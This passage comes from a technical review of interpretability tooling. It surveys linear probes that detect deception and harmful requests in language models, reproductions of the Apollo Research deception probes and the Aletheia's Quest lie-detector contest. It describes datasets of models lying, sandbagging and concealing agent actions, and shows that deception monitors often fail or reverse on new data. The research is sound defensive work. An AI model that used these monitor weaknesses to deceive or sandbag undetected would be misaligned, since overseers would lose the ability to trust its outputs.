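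Khatri stresses that this is not a toxicity detector. GPT-2 is small, the dataset is modest and its labels reflect the raters' biases. He did not test whether the probe withstands attempts to evade it or whether its probabilities are accurate. The published accuracy and F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) for layer 6 imply that the probe caught 117 of the 150 toxic test comments and wrongly flagged 34 of the 150 harmless ones. A gate that refused 23% of harmless requests would be unacceptable on almost any service. Khatri also reports no comparison with a classifier that counts words, which might do about as well on insults.

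The example shows that a probe can go from training to stopping a request with little extra code. It ran on a CPU through Transformers. The GPU tests with vLLM also included aborts, but not with a trained probe.

### Depending on one version of vLLM

The vLLM part of Undercurrent reads undocumented internal structures, and Khatri labels it experimental. Version 0.1.0 supports only vLLM 0.28. It checks the vLLM version at startup and, on the first step, checks that the structures look as expected. It also won't split a model across several GPUs unless the user overrides the restriction. These checks and limits make the library less convenient, but they are right for a monitor. Operators would fix a failed start the same day, but they might not notice for months that the monitor was reading the wrong tensor.

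Supporting only one version is a serious drawback because vLLM changes so quickly. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) reports 1,918 changes in June and a new release about every two weeks. Version 0.20.0 came out in May, and 0.29.0 was out by 9 September. Undercurrent was therefore already a version behind when Khatri reviewed competing tools for the paper in October.

Moving Undercurrent to vLLM 0.29 would require changing and retesting the code that matches activations to requests. Undercurrent forces vLLM to use the first version of its model runner, but according to the release notes, vLLM's *v0.29.0*, the second version is now the default for all models, with a few exceptions. The first runner keeps its records of active requests in the same order as the rows of the batch, and the matching code depends on that order. In the new runner, as vLLM's *Model Runner V2* explains,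 each request keeps a fixed row in a separate table, and the GPU assembles the batch from that table at every step.

Operators who stay on 0.28 miss support for new models and some security fixes, including one in 0.29.0 that prevents a request from tying up the scheduler with an overlong setting. But there are also good reasons to wait before upgrading. Luu recounts that 0.20.0 needed two emergency patches within days because it broke OpenAI's gpt-oss models on some GPUs and slowed DeepSeek V4 on others. vLLM's own developers pin the exact versions of the software they test with, after unannounced updates to Transformers and other packages kept breaking their tests.

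Undercurrent has about 700 automated tests, unusually many for a first release. They run on CPUs, with a stand-in for vLLM's model runner. The GPU tests run only before a release, so a change that breaks the real vLLM integration could go undetected until then. Deployment is also awkward, because the standard `vllm serve` command loads Undercurrent's extension but doesn't run any probes. Users have to build the library into their own server, and the project provides an example to follow.

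Khatri overstates the case when he argues that existing tools for reading activations don't run inside serving engines. His own comparison table lists NNsight as working in vLLM, and it omits *vLLM-lens* and the plugin that *vLLM Hook v0* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) had described in March. Undercurrent does specify more about live operation than the research libraries do, particularly about stopping a request, limiting delays and handling failures. But all published measurements of it come from its author, and by early December 2026 no independent test, criticism or account of outside use had turned up.

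## Reusing code and data released with a paper: the Apollo Research deception probes

Researchers rarely update code released with a single paper, but the release may include data that the libraries lack, such as labelled examples of a model deceiving someone. Several groups have reused the code and data from a 2025 study by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Their results suggest that the study's data have held up better than its main reported figures.

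### The 2025 study

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues published *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* in February 2025 to test whether a probe trained on very simple examples could detect deception in more realistic situations. In their main training set, each factual statement appears twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. As Cooney describes the method, the code removes the last five words of each statement and captures activations at the last five tokens of what remains. The words at those tokens are the same in both versions, so the probe can only distinguish them by the instruction's effect on the model's activations. It could therefore learn to detect an instruction to deceive rather than deception itself.

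The Apollo researchers fitted regularised logistic regression to activations from layer 22 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. A response's score is the average over its tokens. They tested the probe on responses that the same model had written in three kinds of situation:

- In Roleplaying, a simple scenario gives the model an opportunity to lie.
- In Insider Trading, the model acts as a trader who has used inside information and then has to report on the trade.
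- In Sandbagging, the prompt tells the model to do badly on some tasks on purpose.

The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. It caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The researchers still considered this insufficient for a robust defence against deception.

### Checking the published numbers

In August 2026, another researcher recalculated all nine published AUROC values from the scores Apollo released, and every value matched. This check needs no GPU and will still work when the original code no longer runs. But it covers only the last step of the analysis and would not reveal a mistake in the labels or the captured activations.

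Cooney re-implemented the method and could reproduce the reported recall only by following the released code where it differed from the paper. According to the paper, the threshold should flag 1% of Alpaca responses, each scored by the average of its token scores. The code instead pooled the token scores from all responses and took the 99th percentile. Correcting this lowered recall on Roleplaying from 96% to 73.2% but didn't change the AUROC values.

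The code's threshold is too low and its recall too high, which is a little surprising. Scores for single tokens usually vary more than averages over whole responses, so one would expect the opposite. Differences in response length could explain the result. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 harmless responses have 200 tokens each and low average scores, while the other 20 have five tokens each and average scores around 2. The short responses contribute only 100 of the 196,100 tokens, so they barely affect the 99th percentile of token scores. If that percentile is 1, the probe flags all 20 short responses, a false positive rate of 2%. Lowering the rate to 1% requires a threshold of about 2, which makes the probe miss more deceptive responses.

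The original range has been quoted without its conditions. *Avoiding AI Deception*, an article by the safety organisation FAR AI, says that simple probes can identify 95% to 99% of deceptive responses, but the sentence does not include a false positive rate.

### Testing the datasets on smaller models

After checking the AUROC values, the researcher used Apollo's three datasets to train new probes on five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The researcher ran each model on the responses that the 70-billion-parameter Llama had written and captured activations 27.5% of the way through the model, the same relative depth as layer 22 of the Llama's 80 layers. The researcher then averaged the activations over each response and fitted a logistic regression.

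Probes tested on held-out examples from their own training dataset had a mean AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. Across the 30 tests on a different dataset, the mean was 0.468. Probes trained on Roleplaying did worst on Sandbagging, where they ranked most deceptive responses below honest ones:

| Model | AUROC on Sandbagging | AUROC with the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.157 | 0.843 |
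| Gemma 2 2B | 0.186 | 0.814 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.205 | 0.795 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.221 | 0.779 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.273 | 0.727 |

Reversing the sign would make these probes fairly good, but nobody could know to do that without labelled Sandbagging examples. The other 25 tests averaged about 0.52, so transfer was poor on those too.

These results don't contradict Apollo's, as the researcher acknowledges. The test didn't include the 70-billion-parameter model, and Apollo's main probe was trained on instruction pairs instead of Roleplaying responses. The small models also didn't write the deceptive text, and a model with a billion parameters may not represent someone else's answer as deceptive at all, which would leave a probe nothing to detect. The researcher had also set a minimum AUROC of 0.94 for Llama 3.1 8B on Roleplaying before going on to the transfer tests, and the result fell just short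 at 0.9365.

The datasets also differ in format. Roleplaying contains free dialogue, while Sandbagging contains structured answers to multiple-choice questions. Probes trained and tested on Sandbagging scored 0.99 to 1.00 even on the smallest model, which suggests that its labels can be predicted by a shortcut. In a follow-up, the researcher found that the question set an example came from was enough to predict its label with an AUROC of 0.946. Nearly all the deceptive answers were to questions about hazardous knowledge, and nearly all the honest ones were to general-knowledge questions. A probe could therefore score very well by detecting the topic, although the follow-up didn't establish that the probes do this.

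### How much the capture settings matter

The main aim of the follow-up was to find out whether the format had caused the reversal. The researcher replaced each Sandbagging response with one fixed sentence that gave only the selected answer, and tested two ways of pooling on Llama 3.2 3B:

| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

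The fixed sentence raised the AUROC with one kind of pooling and lowered it with the other. With the original responses, averaging only the last four tokens removed the reversal, though the probe was still not much better than chance. The fixed sentence also removed the model's reasoning, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of formatting. It does show that a reported AUROC is hard to interpret unless the report also states which tokens the code averaged.

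The follow-up found two differences between the August test and Apollo's setup. The August test had included the model's earlier reasoning in the score, while Apollo's released settings left it out. The August code had also started a new assistant message where some training responses should have continued an existing one. Fixing this second problem hardly changed the results.

Yoo and Skapars (2026, *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*) trained a probe on Roleplaying and tested it on Sandbagging, using Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the August test. They got an AUROC of 0.606, compared with 0.157 in the August test. They used layer 15 of 32, which had transferred best between datasets in earlier work, while the August test used about layer 9. They also excluded more responses as ambiguous, leaving 231 for training and 621 for testing, compared with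 287 and 932 in the August test. Nobody has tested which difference accounts for the gap. Transfer is weak in both cases, but the strong reversal on this model in the August test, where the AUROC fell far below 0.5, seems to depend on the setup.

### Why the probes don't transfer

Yoo and Skapars argue that when a probe fails on a new dataset, the cause is that training picked the wrong direction, rather than that the model doesn't represent deception there. They reduced the activations to the 100 directions along which the Roleplaying data vary most. A probe trained on Sandbagging reached 0.869 using only those directions. They then searched for the few directions that most help a Roleplaying-trained probe on Sandbagging, and with about 14 of them the probe reached 0.832.

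That search uses labels from the new dataset, so it shows only what is possible. To choose directions without those labels, they had a language model read the texts that scored highest and lowest on each direction and judge whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. Using the 19 directions it rated highest raised the AUROC on one Insider Trading dataset from 0.706 to 0.881, but on Sandbagging only from 0.606 to 0.662. The topic shortcut makes the Sandbagging results harder to interpret, because some of the directions that help there may separate the question sets rather than honest and dishonest answers.

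Other studies also find that deception probes are unusually sensitive to their training data. In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, Kirch and colleagues tested probes for eight model behaviours and found that AUROC fell most for deception when the subject matter changed. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that probes on Gemma 3 models had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but that it collapsed when the writing style changed. Training on several styles restored it to about 0.98 on unseen styles, though a change of style is a milder test than a change from dialogue to multiple-choice questions. Kumar also found that transfer between subject areas failed because the directions differed, not because of the choice of layer.

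It is less clear whether better training pairs would solve the problem. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* attributes 70% of a probe's performance to the instructions in its training data and recommends separate probes for different kinds of deception, such as concealment and exaggeration. Using separate probes improved accuracy by an average of 20% across ten scenarios. But when Cooney tried a more varied set of instruction pairs with the Apollo method on 31 models, the median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers classified correctly) fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

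Cooney's results also show that a probe's threshold may not carry over to models trained to lie. The Apollo-style probe's median AUROC fell from 0.91 on lies that a prompt had requested from the corresponding base models to 0.75 on lies from the trained models, while its balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52. The scores still partly distinguished lies from honest answers, but the threshold set on Alpaca barely did. Anyone who reuses a probe should set a new threshold on harmless text similar to the text it will monitor.

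### Aletheia's Quest

In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build lie detectors for language models in a contest led by Cadenza Labs with NDIF and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. According to the contest's official page, Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a statement is a lie if the model believes it is false. The organisers ran the contest on NDIF through NNsight, using models from three families with 27 to 120 billion parameters.

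EleutherAI, which entered a team, published results for the organisers' baseline detectors on the two validation datasets, Iris and Notus. These are the AUROC values for three probes and for a language model that judged only the text:

| Baseline | Iris: Nemotron | Iris: Qwen | Iris: Gemma | Notus: Nemotron | Notus: Qwen | Notus: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.475 | 0.950 | 0.812 | 0.548 | 0.617 | 0.464 |
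| Follow-up probe | 0.479 | 0.989 | 0.753 | 0.507 | 0.480 | 0.583 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.491 | 0.854 | 0.338 | 0.507 | 0.495 | 0.705 |
| Text judge | 0.970 | 0.964 | 0.949 | 0.611 | 0.526 | 0.530 |

Cooney designed the Did-You-Lie probe, which reads the activation where the model answers yes or no when asked whether it has just lied. On Iris, the probe ranked Qwen's lies well but tended to rank Gemma's in reverse. None of the probes did well on Notus across all three model families.

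EleutherAI's team trained more than ten linear probes, mostly by difference of means. Many looked promising on the development data but dropped to chance or below on the leaderboard. After the contest, the team tested the five probes it still had on a wide range of deception datasets. Each did very well on some datasets but showed a statistically significant reversal on at least one. With 28 datasets and the usual 5% significance level, a probe with no signal would have about an even chance of at least one such reversal. A single reversal is therefore weak evidence, and its size matters more, but the leaderboard results and the August test make it hard to dismiss the pattern as chance.

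The team's final entry used one probe, and only for conversations that involved tools and contained no factual claims to check. The team built this probe by comparing models that lied when instructed to with models that stayed honest despite the instruction. This improves on Apollo's pairs because both groups received the same instruction. But the probe can't have contributed much to the overall result. The full entry, which also used the model's assessment of its own answers, had a mean AUROC of 0.945, compared with 0.926 for the team's text-only method. Another team, SAIN Groningen, overtook both entries on the last day.

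### The code and test battery from the contest

EleutherAI has released its best detectors in a public repository, together with the datasets it used to test the five probes. The team calls this collection of 28 datasets and 6,168 examples the gauntlet. It covers factual lies, false claims of ignorance, secret keeping, sandbagging, agents that conceal what they did, and hallucinations. Some come from Apollo's insider-trading work, Liars' Bench (an earlier benchmark by Cadenza Labs), and Cooney's study, and the team created others.

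This collection of datasets is probably a better first test of a new deception probe than any single dataset, because it can reveal reversals that an average would hide. It is too small for fine comparisons, since the datasets average 220 examples and a result near chance on one of them is uncertain by about 0.08 in either direction.

Anyone who uses the collection also relies on the labels of its sources. EleutherAI points out that Liars' Bench counts an answer as a lie even if the model first states the truth and announces that it will now be deceptive. Cooney had a language model check another part of Liars' Bench, where the prompt pressures models to answer questions about hazardous knowledge incorrectly. The checking model disagreed with the supposedly correct answer for 34% of the examples labelled as lies. It is worth reading a few dozen examples before training on them.

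### Published weights without working code

The UK AI Security Institute has published trained probes as well as datasets. Cooney (2025), in *Apollo-Style Deception Probe for deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3.2*, offers 296 versions of one probe, trained with different layers and settings. In May 2026, the example code on that page imported its loading function from a package that wasn't yet public, with a comment that the code would work once the package was released. Cooney warned that the institute had not found these probes reliable and suggested using them mainly as baselines.

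Loading code has since become public. By 5 June 2026, version 0.1.0 of AI Security Institute's *lie_detectors* was on the Python package index. If `activations` holds the captured vectors for each layer, a user can run a Did-You-Lie probe like this:

```python
from lie_detectors import get_probe

probe = get_probe("ai-safety-institute/dyl-qwen-qwen3.5-122b-a10b-fp8")
h = activations[probe.layer]
is_lie = probe(h) > probe.threshold
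```

It isn't clear whether the package can load the older Apollo-style probes. By default it looks for a file called `probe.pt`, but the default file for the DeepSeek probe has a different name, so users would at least have to specify the filename.

Users need a separate tool, such as vLLM-Lens, to capture activations, because the package doesn't do this. The loaded probe supplies the layer and the threshold, but the user has to choose which tokens to take activations from. A Did-You-Lie probe needs the activation at the yes-or-no answer to the follow-up question. An Apollo-style probe needs an average over the model's answer, excluding its reasoning. With the wrong tokens, the code above would still run, but the results would be meaningless.

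FAR AI's model card for its *Diverse Deception Linear Probe* avoids this problem with a few lines of code that cover both capture and scoring. The code reads the last token's activation from entry 21 in Transformers' list of hidden states (layer 20 for a hook) and then computes

s = w·((h − m)/σ) + b

where m and σ are the mean and spread of each entry in the training data, and the division is entry by entry. The weights w are of little use without m and σ. A developer can avoid having to publish them by folding them into the probe, with w′ = w/σ and b′ = b − w′·m, so that the score is simply w′·h + b′.

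Even complete weights work directly only on the model they came from. The August researcher couldn't run Apollo's original probe on the smaller models because their activations have fewer entries, and a simple attempt to use only some of the entries gave results near chance. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) reports better results from moving probes between models. For properties of the input, the moved probes kept at least 94% of the original probes' advantage over chance. For sycophancy, a behaviour of the model, the AUROC of logistic regression probes fell from 0.82 to 0.62, partly because models behave differently on the same prompt and so need different labels. Deception is also a behaviour, so training a new probe on the new model's own responses is probably safer.

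### What to include in a release

Another Aletheia's Quest entry, Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe*, is a good example of a complete release. It contains the weights, scaling values and threshold in one file, with a checksum so users can confirm they have the version the team submitted. The description gives the model, the layer and the tokens to average. The repository includes the training code and a list of datasets, but rebuilding the probe requires an NDIF key.

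Each part of a release allows a different kind of reuse:

| Part | What others can do with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and labels | Recalculate the results without a GPU | The August check of nine AUROC values |
| Transcripts and labels | Train and test probes on other models | The tests on five small models |
| Weights, scaling values and threshold | Run the same probe on the same model | Team JSR's probe file |
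| Capture settings | Obtain matching activations | The layer and token position on FAR AI's card |
| Working code and package versions | Find differences between the paper and the method | Cooney's threshold correction |

The capture settings should include the exact model revision, the chat template, how the code numbers layers, and which tokens it leaves out. They take up less than a page, but they are the easiest part to forget because the original researchers already have them in their code. Only the code will stop working without maintenance, so researchers who don't plan to maintain it can keep most of their work usable by saving the scores, transcripts and settings as plain text and the weights as simple arrays.

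## Choosing a codebase for a safety project

The table shows the state of the main codebases in early December 2026. Figures with an earlier date were current then and may have changed since.

| Codebase | Job | Models | Probe types | Built-in evaluation | Largest scale shown | Licence | Latest release | Active maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Capture | 15,000+ in 140+ architecture families (September) | None | None | 30 billion parameters | MIT | 3.1.0 (latest in May) | Two |
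| NNsight | Capture, local or remote | Any PyTorch model | None | None | 671 billion, hosted | MIT | 0.8.4 (23 November) | NDIF team |
| nnterp | Capture with uniform layer names | 26 tested model classes (December 2025) | None | None | None published | MIT | 1.3.0 (latest in October) | Dumas, with the NDIF team |
| lmprobe | Capture and training | Transformers models, NDIF | Linear, or any scikit-learn classifier | Metrics and baselines | 126-layer model, in shared activations | MIT | 0.10.3 (22 April) | One |
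| probelab | Training | Any, from saved activations | Logistic, attention and others | Metrics | None published | See repository | See repository | One |
| vLLM-Lens | Capture and steering in vLLM | vLLM models | None | Through Inspect | 1 trillion | MIT | 1.1.0 (14 April, latest in May) | One main developer, at AISI |
| vLLM Hook | Capture and steering in vLLM | vLLM models | One example probe | None | None published | See repository | v1 (November) | Three, at IBM |
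| vLLM's own feature | Capture to files | vLLM models | None | None | None published | Apache 2.0 | Part of each vLLM release | vLLM's developers |
| Undercurrent | Running probes live | Transformers models, vLLM 0.28 | The user's own | None | 124 million, in speed tests | Apache 2.0 | 0.1.0 | One |

NeuroX and Probe-Ably are left out because a new project has little reason to use them, and CCS-Lib is left out because it is mainly useful for comparing unsupervised methods. The licence will rarely affect the choice, since MIT and Apache 2.0 both let people change the code and use it commercially. The task and the size of the model narrow the options much faster, and the main difference between the remaining codebases is how well they are maintained.

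### Signs of upkeep

A project's release history shows whether anyone is still working on it. piwheels, a site that builds Python packages for the Raspberry Pi, lists 25 releases of TransformerLens from version 2.0.1 in June 2024 to 2.16.1 in June 2025, no more than 12 weeks apart. lmprobe was last released in April 2026. A small training library may not need many changes, but Transformers had 16 minor releases in the following six months, and users can't assume that lmprobe works with all of them.

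The number of people who can publish a release also matters, because a project stalls if the only person who can do it is ill or changes jobs. The package index PyPI shows how each file was uploaded. NNsight 0.8.4 came from an automated workflow on GitHub, so the next release doesn't have to depend on one person's password. lmprobe and vLLM-Lens use the same method. nnterp 1.3.0 has no record of an automated workflow, which suggests that someone uploaded it by hand. Such a record proves only where a file came from, and PyPI warns that it doesn't audit packages.

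One way to test how well a project is maintained is to take the ten latest bug reports that are at least a month old and count how many a maintainer has answered. This is more informative than the number of open issues, since popular projects attract more of them.

A library's declared requirements show which versions of PyTorch, Transformers and vLLM it accepts. Without an upper limit, the installer may pick a newly released version. An exact version pin prevents this but can conflict with other packages. A good compromise is a loose requirement plus a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package the developers tested, including indirect dependencies. vLLM's developers use lock files for their tests and rerun the full test suite whenever they update those files. Luu writes that breakages from dependencies have since stopped being a recurring problem.

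Tests against a reference model matter especially for probing because wrong activations rarely cause a crash. TransformerLens compares each adapter's output with the original Hugging Face model's, and its *TransformerBridge Models* has a column for the date the developers verified each model.

Finally, users can learn from a deprecation policy how long their code will keep working. In 2024 Meyer named two features that TransformerLens would remove in version 3.0, and Larson removed them in April 2026. Larson also promises that code written for 3.0 will work throughout version 3. NNsight is still below version 1.0, so by convention any release may change its interface.

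Stars and downloads are much less informative to a researcher. A star is a bookmark that a GitHub user added and probably never removed. SourcePulse's *TransformerLens by TransformerLensOrg* counted 2,593 stars for TransformerLens in April 2026, when developers were changing the code almost daily. OpenAI's transformer-debugger had about 4,000, although nobody had updated it for a year.

Download counts include automated installs. A project that runs 50 tests a day and reinstalls the package for each one adds 350 downloads a week, equal to about 5% of NNsight's roughly 6,800 weekly downloads in March. Such problems also affect combined health scores. depscope gave NDIF's NNsight 66 points out of 100 in March and TransformerLens 75 in May, with part of the gap due to popularity. Both got zero out of 15 for community, even though TransformerLens had 90 contributors by 2024.

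### How fast Transformers changes

Hugging Face released Transformers 5.0.0 on 26 January 2026. OverCtrl's *release notes* (2026), a copy of the official notes, describes it as the first major release in five years, with 1,200 changes since the previous minor version. By 29 October, Hugging Face had reached version 5.22.0, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026). That is an average of one minor version every 12 to 13 days.

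Most of these versions won't affect a given capture library. But if each had a 5% chance of breaking something the library relies on, the chance of at least one break in 22 versions would be 1 − 0.95²² = 68%.

The release notes for Transformers 5.21.0, from 26 October, list four breaking changes. The release also stopped vLLM from loading some models that come with their own code. Hugging Face fixed this three days later in 5.21.1, and on the same day released 5.22.0, which had another breaking change. According to its notes, 5.21.0 also raised the minimum Python version to 3.11. NNsight 0.8.4, the newest version, still supports 3.10, so a researcher who installs it on Python 3.10 could get an older Transformers without noticing.

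Adapting to such changes takes work. To support version 5, TransformerLens' contributors had to handle a different way of decoding batches of tokens, a new place for position settings, and a new format for the scores that assign tokens to experts. A vLLM plugin also has to keep up with vLLM's releases, which come every two weeks.

Some companies deliberately use older software versions. NVIDIA's *vLLM Release 26.07*, a ready-made software package from July 2026, contains Transformers 5.6.1, from a series that Hugging Face had superseded in April. Most research projects should likewise choose versions at the start and keep them until the end. Work on new models is an exception. Transformers added support for Mistral Large 4 in version 5.22.0, so anyone who wanted to probe the model through Transformers in the week of that release needed a version that maintainers of capture libraries had hardly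 had time to test.

### A layer sweep on an 8-billion-parameter model

Suppose a researcher with one 24 GB GPU wants to know which layer of Llama 3.1 8B best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The weights take 16 GB at 16 bits, so the model fits. Storing one vector per layer for each of 2,000 labelled prompts takes only 0.5 GB across all 32 layers.

lmprobe is the best choice here because it captures the activations, trains a probe on each layer and runs the baselines:

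```python
from lmprobe import Probe

result = Probe.sweep_layers(
    model="meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct",
    positive_prompts=harmful_train,
    negative_prompts=harmless_train,
    layers="all",
    classifier="logistic_regression",
)
best = result.best_layer(validation_texts, validation_labels)
```

Depending on one developer is a small risk here because, if lmprobe stops working, the researcher can capture the activations with a hook and refit the probes in scikit-learn within a day. It is safest to install lmprobe with a version of Transformers from around April 2026, when lmprobe's latest release came out.

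Choosing the best of 32 layers by validation AUROC overstates how well that layer performs. With 300 validation prompts, each AUROC is uncertain by about 0.02. If all the layers were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest AUROC would be about 0.04 too high. Neighbouring layers tend to make similar errors, so the actual overestimate is smaller, but the published figure should still come from separate test prompts.

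If the probe had to read every token, as attention probes do, the researcher would instead capture activations with nnterp or a hook and train the probe in probelab. TransformerLens or nnterp would be better for capture if the researcher wanted to compare many architectures, or to edit activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. For a 70-billion-parameter model, lmprobe can send the same job to NDIF, if the researcher has access.

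### Lie-detection probes on a model of over 700 billion parameters

vLLM-Lens is the best choice for a model the size of GLM-5 because it is the only codebase in the table with published results above 700 billion parameters. AISI ran GLM-5 on 20 H100 GPUs and processed 371 examples in under six minutes. At that rate, 5,000 training answers of similar length would take about 77 minutes, or 26 GPU-hours.

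Storing the activations takes some planning. At a width of 7,168, typical of models this large, three layers of activations for 5,000 answers of 300 tokens each take up 65 GB. Averaging over each answer's tokens as it arrives reduces this to 0.2 GB but rules out other ways of pooling later, so it makes sense to keep the activations for every token in a few hundred answers.

The main risk is an incompatible version of vLLM. vLLM-Lens 1.1.0 came out in April, before vLLM 0.20.0, and vLLM had reached 0.29.0 by September. A model released in the autumn may need a vLLM version that this release of the plugin doesn't support. Before reserving 20 GPUs, the researcher should look for a newer release of vLLM-Lens, then test it on a small model with the vLLM version that the large model requires.

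If the two versions are incompatible, vLLM's own hidden-state feature is the best fallback, because it changes with the engine. NNsight is more flexible for activations from inside attention, and a group with enough GPUs could run it on its own copy of NDIF's server. For a group without that hardware, a smaller model is the realistic option, since the largest model on NDIF's list in June had 671 billion parameters.

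The choice of software won't determine whether the probe detects lies. Deception probes often fail on new datasets, so a project that uses them should spend at least as much effort on test data as on capturing activations.

### A trained probe on live traffic

Suppose a company has a linear probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. It serves an 8-billion-parameter model with vLLM, one GPU per copy, and gets a million requests a day. The company should start by running Undercurrent on 5% of the traffic in asynchronous mode, which records scores without blocking anyone.

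Undercurrent's limitations are tolerable on that scale. It needs vLLM 0.28 and slows generation by turning off CUDA graph replay, but only a small part of the service would be affected. The trial would also show how often the probe flags harmless requests, which is the most important practical question. If the threshold flags 0.1% of requests, 50,000 requests a day produce about 50 flags, few enough for staff to read them all. Two days would produce about 100 flags, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%. Reading flagged requests doesn't show what the probe missed, so the company should also send known attacks through the same server.

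If the probe does well, the company has to decide how to run it on all requests. Undercurrent has the controls for stopping an answer, but it loses graph replay, which could require many more GPUs on a busy service. vLLM Hook v1 is the better candidate because it keeps graph replay and has three maintainers. However, IBM hasn't published a figure for its slowdown, and the company would probably have to write the blocking logic itself.

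Undercurrent would be enough for a small service with spare GPU capacity, but normally not if the model is split across several GPUs. If the company doesn't need to stop anything in real time, it can leave the live server unchanged and run saved conversations through a capture library overnight.

### Checks before trusting a result

The first check is to compare captured activations with those from plain Transformers. If `h` holds one vector per token from the layer that a hook finds at index 15, the comparison takes a few lines:

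```python
out = hf_model(**tokens, output_hidden_states=True)
ref = out.hidden_states[16][0].float()
error = (h.float() - ref).norm(dim=-1) / ref.norm(dim=-1)
print(error.max())
```

In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest error should be around 0.001 or less. At 16 bits, an error of a percent or so may be mere rounding. It is worth using several texts of different lengths, both alone and in a batch. The pattern of errors often reveals the cause:

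| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| `h` matches entry 15 or 17 instead | The library numbers layers differently |
| Only the shorter texts in a batch differ | The code reads padding tokens |
| Each vector is off by the same amount in every entry | Old TransformerLens processing removed the mean |
| Every vector is off by the same factor | One side rescales the weights |
| The same text gives different results each time | The model is in training mode |
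| The error is close to 1 | The code captures the wrong tensor |

Activations that are off by a constant factor are easy to miss. While adding RWKV-4 to TransformerLens, contributors at one point turned off a rescaling step on only one side of a comparison, and activations from layer 6 onwards differed by exactly a factor of two. Doubling every activation doesn't change how a linear probe ranks examples, so the AUROC stays the same. But the probe's bias doesn't double, so a threshold chosen on the original activations will be wrong.

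The reference implementation's output can vary too. In a tiny Bamba model with random weights, the same contributors found that the output of Hugging Face's own code differed by 0.019 depending on whether it reused stored results from earlier tokens. Running the reference both ways shows how much difference is normal.

Few researchers can run a 700-billion-parameter model in plain Transformers. The rest can make the comparison on a smaller model of the same architecture, then check that the large model gives sensible answers with activation capture turned on. This would still miss faults that appear only at full size.

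The next step is to reproduce a known result. lmprobe's tutorial is convenient for this because it uses a model with half a billion parameters and a public dataset of statements about cities. Its layer 9 probe was 95.6% accurate. With the same data split, a correct setup should match that accuracy to within one or two test statements. With a new split of 298 test statements, a gap of up to about 3 percentage points could be due to chance. A larger gap means that something in the setup differs, such as the layer, the token or the scaling.

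The researcher should then run the baselines on the same training and test texts as the probe. The most informative baselines are word counts, text length and the best of many random directions. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 adds little on a dataset where word counts reach 0.94.

Testing the probe on a second dataset is the hardest check. The researcher should fix the probe's sign and threshold before looking at the new labels, because choosing the better sign afterwards can make a failed probe appear to work.

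The last step is to record versions and settings. `pip freeze` lists every installed package, but the model's exact revision, chat template, number format and type of attention have to be recorded separately. Saving activations for ten texts with these notes takes less than a megabyte, and comparing new activations with them after an upgrade quickly shows whether anything has changed.

### Saving the probe

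lmprobe saves probes as pickle files. Pickle is Python's built-in way of storing objects, and a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding them. These instructions can call any function, as this harmless example shows:

```python
import pickle

class Surprise:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("this ran on loading",))

pickle.loads(pickle.dumps(Surprise()))
```

Loading the object prints the message. An attacker could replace `print` with a function that deletes files or copies passwords. PyTorch's `.pt` files also use pickle, although recent versions of PyTorch block most function calls by default when loading them.

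The safetensors format stores only arrays of numbers, with a short header that gives their names and sizes. Loading it can't run code. A linear probe with 4,096 weights takes up 16 KB:

```python
import numpy as np
from safetensors.numpy import save_file

save_file({
    "w": clf.coef_[0].astype(np.float32),
    "b": clf.intercept_.astype(np.float32),
}, "probe.safetensors")
```

Here `clf` is a logistic regression from scikit-learn. Everything else goes into a settings file that people can read:

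```json
{
  "model": "meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct",
  "revision": "full commit identifier",
  "layer": "output of model.model.layers[15]",
  "tokens": "last prompt token, after the chat template",
  "scaling": "already folded into w and b",
  "threshold": 1.7,
  "transformers": "5.6.1",
  "example_scores": {"How do I bake bread?": -3.2}
}
```

The example scores are the most useful entry, because a new user can run the same texts and find out at once whether the setup matches. The two approaches compare as follows:

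| | Pickle | safetensors and a settings file |
|---|---|---|
| Can run code on loading | Yes | No |
| Keeps scaling and other steps | Automatically | Only if the researcher includes them |
| Works with other library versions | Not reliably | Yes |
| Works outside Python | Hardly | Yes |

Pickle is convenient for a researcher's own files during an experiment. Safetensors is clearly better for a probe that other people will load or that will run on a company's servers. The same applies to captured activations, which vLLM Hook can save in either format.

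### A shared library or a few hooks

The best argument for a shared library is that everyone gets the fix when one user finds a bug. Few researchers writing their own code would test dozens of architectures against the originals, as TransformerLens' contributors do, or catch a changed return type on the day it was released, as nnterp's tests did. Sharing is also cheap, since the $10,000 Meyer requested on Manifund for two months' work comes to less than $20 for each public repository that uses TransformerLens.

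A project that probes the residual stream of one model needs only about ten lines of hook code. With fixed versions of PyTorch and Transformers, that code doesn't need maintenance. The researcher can read all of it, and it has no hidden defaults, such as adding an extra beginning-of-sequence token. By contrast, depscope lists 22 direct dependencies for TransformerLens and 18 for NNsight, any of which can cause a version conflict.

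Coding agents have strengthened the case for writing project-specific code, since they can write a working hook in minutes. But they also make shared libraries easier to maintain. For example, Claude helped write adapters for TransformerLens.

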